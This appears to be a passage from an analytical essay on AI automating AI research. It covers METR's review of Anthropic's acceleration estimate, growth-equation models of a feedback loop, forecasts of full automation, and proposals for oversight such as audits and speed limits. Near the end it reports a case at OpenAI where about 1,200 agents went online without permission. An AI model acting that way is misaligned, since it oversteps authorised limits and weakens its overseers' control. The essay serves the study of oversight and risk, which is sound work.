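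METR kept control of its conclusions and was free to disclose that material had been redacted, but outsiders can examine the case for a roughly twofold acceleration only through the index. On its own, the index is consistent with almost anything from no change to a tripling. Outsiders have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports the middle of that range, and even the METR team wasn't unanimous. The case for 80% looks weaker still from the outside because it depends more heavily on evidence that only METR can see.

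METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but a second evaluator's analysis of the same data would be very useful.

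### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
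2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic treats this as an early warning. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of the danger, a regime in which automation compounds and produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year. Anthropic plans to finish several safeguards before its models reach the threshold, including ambitious security projects and complete logs of all critical AI development. If the models reached it earlier than planned, those safeguards would not be ready.

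AI could also reach the policy's threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, but that is further off. Anthropic tests for this with CoBench, in which a model tries to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to stand in for its researchers would score about 85%.

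In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

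METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In early November, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings and the policy, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that if AI has doubled the pace, the labour uplift must be far more than two.

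Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI mattered, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which it notes may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% higher than that average, a 1.9x acceleration falls to 1.6x.

The second condition can also be read in two ways. If AI alone has to double the pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. If a doubling only has to be "plausibly" due to AI, METR's findings are probably enough. But the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved most.

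Since measurements can't distinguish a 1.8-fold speedup from a 2.2-fold one, waiting for proof that the pace has doubled would defeat the purpose of an early warning. The condition also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, and Anthropic has said it may meet the threshold imminently, which is close to expecting one. Cotra's conclusion therefore seems a reasonable reading of the policy, even though the evidence that the pace has already doubled is uncertain.

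### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Pretraining loss can measure the pace of progress without relying on benchmarks that saturate. The internal data METR saw at Anthropic included pretraining metrics, as Mowshowitz notes, but the public part of its case centres on AECI.

A change in the pace of progress would be hard to interpret. On a fixed scaling curve, each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last, so the loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate.

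Suppose a company's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software) has been growing tenfold a year, and the loss then starts to fall twice as fast. If the curve relating loss to effective compute stayed the same, effective compute would have to grow at least a hundredfold a year. More likely, the curve would have changed, because the company had found methods with a steeper curve or because its training data had come to resemble the test more closely.

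A given fall in loss also does not correspond to a fixed gain in research ability, and pretraining loss leaves out what models gain in post-training. It also cannot show what caused an acceleration, because the loss falls in the same way whether people or agents find the improvements.

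## Whether faster research makes itself faster still

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but we can't infer from this how the pace will change next. Better models do more of the research on their successors, which speeds up progress. But each advance also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find, which slows progress down. Progress will keep accelerating if the first effect is stronger, but if the second is stronger, the boost from AI will gradually wear off.

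### A model of the feedback loop

Economists study this contest with a growth equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work, and let L be research labour. The growth rate of A is

$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the stepping-on-toes parameter, which is below 1 when researchers repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the software is four times as good.

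While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many agents when its software becomes twice as good, so L rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling therefore takes 87% as long as the last if λ − β is 0.2, and 115% as long if it is −0.2. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

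| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Economists call the end point of such growth a singularity. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the equation must stop applying before that point.

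Even a loop that slows down, as in the bottom row, can change a great deal. Suppose software doubles in quality every year until full automation suddenly gives the laboratory a hundred times as much labour. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, growth becomes ten times as fast at first and then slows. After about six and a half years, growth is back to its old pace and the software is 100,000 times as good as it was before automation. Without automation, it would have become about 90 times as good in that time.

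#### What the model leaves out about compute

The equation holds the number of chips fixed and treats labour as the only input to research, as though experiments needed no chips. The answer to whether faster research makes itself faster still can depend on that second assumption.

The same growth history can support opposite forecasts, depending on how labour and compute contribute to research. In a hypothetical laboratory, staff doubled every year while experiment compute grew 3.3-fold and software efficiency tripled. If only labour matters, this history implies that λ is about 1.6 times β, so the loop would accelerate after automation. If labour and compute matter equally, λ is about 1.2 times β. The loop would then slow down, because automation increases only labour, and acceleration would require λ to be more than twice β. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs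 in the same proportion, both inputs grow and the loop accelerates, but only just.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question as whether the returns to software research are above one (λ/β > 1 in this notation). They consider the objections that discovering better algorithms may take rapidly growing amounts of compute and that the time needed to train each new system may limit the pace.

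λ may not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That is implausible, because research has to divide into different useful tasks that people or agents can do at once and then recombine. If λ were 0.7 for thousands of researchers and 0.4 for millions, a loop with β at 0.5 would accelerate at first and then slow down. Epoch AI's essay still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, probably a later one.

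### Cotra's calculation

METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a way to estimate one of the numbers in the equation. Cotra works backwards from the finding that capabilities are improving twice as fast to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working.

Her measure of capability is effective compute, so the growth rates of training compute and compute multipliers add up. If s is the old growth rate of compute multipliers, k is that of training compute, and k hasn't changed, then doubling the total requires compute multipliers to grow faster by a factor of

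$$\frac{2(s+k)-k}{s} = 2+\frac{k}{s}$$

Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, which implies that training compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as software did. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To estimate how much labour this takes, she assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Labour must then increase by the square of the software speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

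Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She compares it to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, and she doubts that Anthropic could have got the same speed-up however many people it hired.

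#### Testing the assumptions

The starting figure matters most, because squaring magnifies any error in it. The table shows the first two steps for other values of the acceleration due to AI.

| Overall acceleration due to AI | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

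METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x or 3x, so its evidence is compatible with an uplift from about 2x to 25x.

Squaring the software speed-up gives the required labour uplift only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. At an elasticity of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of only 3.2 to 5.8. At 0.83, the same speed-up requires an uplift of 4.5 to 12. At 0.5, extra labour can at most double output, so AI labour alone could not have produced a speed-up of 2.5. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, compute can't be that strict a limit yet.

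The last step, from 4–9 to 10, depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If software used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months, it is now 2.3 times as good as it would have been on the old trend. With λ at 1, the uplift needed today would be about 32 if β is 1, 14 if β is 0.5, and 10 if β is 0.3. All three figures would be lower if the acceleration began gradually. So Cotra's figure of 10 fits best if ideas are getting harder to find fairly slowly, or if most of the acceleration is very recent.

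Cotra notes that the calculated figure of 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's informal staff polls. This agreement is only weak support, because the calculation could easily have given 5 or 20.

#### From a faster pace to a rising one

Cotra warns in the essay that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The calculation above doesn't show that it will. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines whether it will by dividing the loop into three stages and checking what METR's findings imply for each.

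In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks the evidence for this is now much stronger, because capability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress and produced far more extra labour than he would have expected from that rise.

The second stage turns labour into research progress. Progress sped up even though training compute did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. But compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and some algorithms may appear only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

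In the third stage, research effort improves the models. Davidson sees slightly stronger evidence here too, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up instead has reason to raise their estimate of how much research effort improves the models, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way". That seems right, because a doubling of the pace is evidence of how large this boost is, but doesn't settle how the next boost will compare with it, which is what λ − β describes.

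### When small gains grow into larger ones

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates fast progress from self-reinforcing progress with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. Burtsev's σ, which is unrelated to the elasticity, is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Small gains lead to larger ones over successive development cycles when R is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1.

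Suppose a small gain could raise research productivity by 3%, 60% of that benefit is realized, and progress becomes 1.5% harder. R is then 1.8/1.5, or 1.2. If reviewers fall behind and only 40% of the benefit is realized, R drops to 0.8, even though the AI is equally capable. The simple growth equation assumes the full benefit is realized, so R equals λ/β.

The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. In Burtsev's basic model, it also doesn't depend on how fast research is going, because more money, people or chips speed up both the gains and the rise in difficulty. A laboratory could therefore double its pace while R stays below 1, or cross the threshold months before anyone noticed an acceleration. METR's finding is consistent with either case.

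The length of a development cycle limits how fast even a strong loop can run. A small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.2 and there is a new model every six months, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a new model every month, it could double in under four months.

The loop may also stop. Burtsev models a research paradigm in which difficulty rises without bound as capability approaches a limit. In his reference case, σ is 2 at the start and 4 halfway to the limit. If χa stayed at 3, R would begin at 1.5 and fall to 1 a third of the way to the limit. A new architecture could move the limit and restart the process.

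Several laboratories can also sustain a feedback loop together that none could sustain alone. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the pair has an R of 1.1.

Nobody has measured R for a real company. Burtsev notes that existing tests measure what AI can do in research but not how much an improvement raises the productivity of later development. The AIDE² ignition test was designed to measure something similar on a small scale, but its results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

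#### When the loop includes chips and money

The equation so far holds chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, adds two wider feedback loops. In one, progress in each research field helps the others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

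In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough, a condition that is hard to meet.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the condition depends only on labour's share of the economy, how steeply returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks AI has automated. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough to meet the condition. Returns have diminished much less in chip research than elsewhere, so automating that work would have an unusually large effect.

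The 13% isn't comparable with the 26% of Anthropic's model development that Claude led in August, because the 13% covers fully automated tasks across the whole economy, and Claude did none of Anthropic's work fully autonomously. The result also depends on diminishing returns continuing at past rates when research effort is far larger than ever before, an assumption that Epoch AI's essay on parallel research calls implausible.

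### Forecasts of full automation

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI, a milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

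METR's report was their biggest single reason. They estimate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
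| Extend the share of work that AI leads at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give fairly similar results, but they aren't independent, since most of them use data from one company over about a year. Mowshowitz cites a separate extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. That forecast also extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures.

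There is particular reason to doubt the February date. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, so keeping only the runs that match that figure means keeping the most extreme ones. The better conclusion may be that the model is wrong. When the group also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues are still looking for what went wrong and warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

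Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040. He discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

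Erdil traces the difference to whether better AI can keep finding large improvements with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. He accepts that such a loop could exist, but doubts the evidence shows it would continue through many tenfold improvements. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, would then disappear quickly.

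Erdil has the stronger argument on this question. The measured acceleration covers about a year in which companies also added people and chips, so it is weak evidence about how a feedback loop would run for many doublings on fixed resources. But a 10–20% chance within three years is not reassuring, and both men think governments need a plan.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital or a court would still need time to test a new system, decide who is responsible for its errors and reorganise its work. This argument is weaker inside an AI company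 than in the wider economy, because the company can give its own researchers a new model before the public sees it.

### Why researchers still disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers. The researchers disagreed about what would follow and when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies.

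Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. They cited competitive advantage in 12 interviews, and in ten they said that serving customers takes up chips the company could use for its own research. Others thought companies would have to release their systems because they need revenue and investors. Nearly all the participants favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response if crossed.

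These counts don't represent the field as a whole very well. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to take part. The interviews also took place a year before METR's assessment.

CSET, the Georgetown policy group, found that participants in its 2025 workshop often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. Its report sets out four pictures:

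- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of research, the speed-up rises from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and every bottleneck soon gives way.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share of research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some activities, such as coding, and the ones it can't automate set the pace.
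- **Expanding pie:** progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

In the growth equation, λ is greater than β in an explosion and less than β in a fizzle. In the other two pictures, the assumption that AI labour can replace all human labour is false.

New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. People who expect fast progress can blame AI's failures at simple tasks on poor software tools and predict that the problem will soon disappear. If AI takes over more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that these were the easy ones to specify and check. A bottleneck that nobody has observed may not exist, or research may not have reached it yet.

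The workshop suggested tracking whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, and how much compute companies devote to experiments that AI designed. A company that trusted AI's research judgement would give those experiments a growing share of its compute. The acceleration measured since the workshop is evidence against any bottleneck that would have prevented research from doubling its pace, but not against one that starts to matter only at five times the old pace.

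### Oversight at higher speed

Faster progress leaves less time to test each system and build safeguards for it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At twice the old pace, the company's models improved as much in that time as they once did in 22 weeks, so an outside evaluation is out of date by the time it appears. The workshop report adds that automated research would probably produce fewer results that people can understand, when they also have less time to review them.

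In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a warning about AI systems speeding up their own development. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they pointed to a case at OpenAI, where roughly 1,200 of the company's own agents had gone online without permission. The company then paused training of its most capable models. The researchers also cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

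The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, so their recommendations aren't company policy. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they recommend that governments place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much research AI does and how fast capabilities are improving. They also recommend that governments prepare ways to slow an intelligence explosion, such as a speed limit on capability growth, safety requirements for continuing development, and the ability to shut down dangerous experiments. International agreements would need verification, so the researchers want governments to develop methods for it in advance.

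#### The companies' proposals

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Pachocki proposed using perplexity as the measure, which is calculated directly from a model's loss and indicates how well the model predicts text.

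On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but listed several problems with it. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. A limit on it would also push them to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture.

A speed limit would keep progress slow enough for testers to handle, whether that progress comes from AI, hiring or more chips. Nobody would need to measure λ, β or R to apply it. A capability limit would give testers a fixed point at which to stop and check, but a company could reach that point very quickly.

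The AI Futures Project wants to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. A pause by one company would slow progress less than that company's own pace suggests. If laboratories learn from one another's advances, as the pair in Burtsev's example do, the others could keep the loop going, and the company that paused could use their findings when it resumed.
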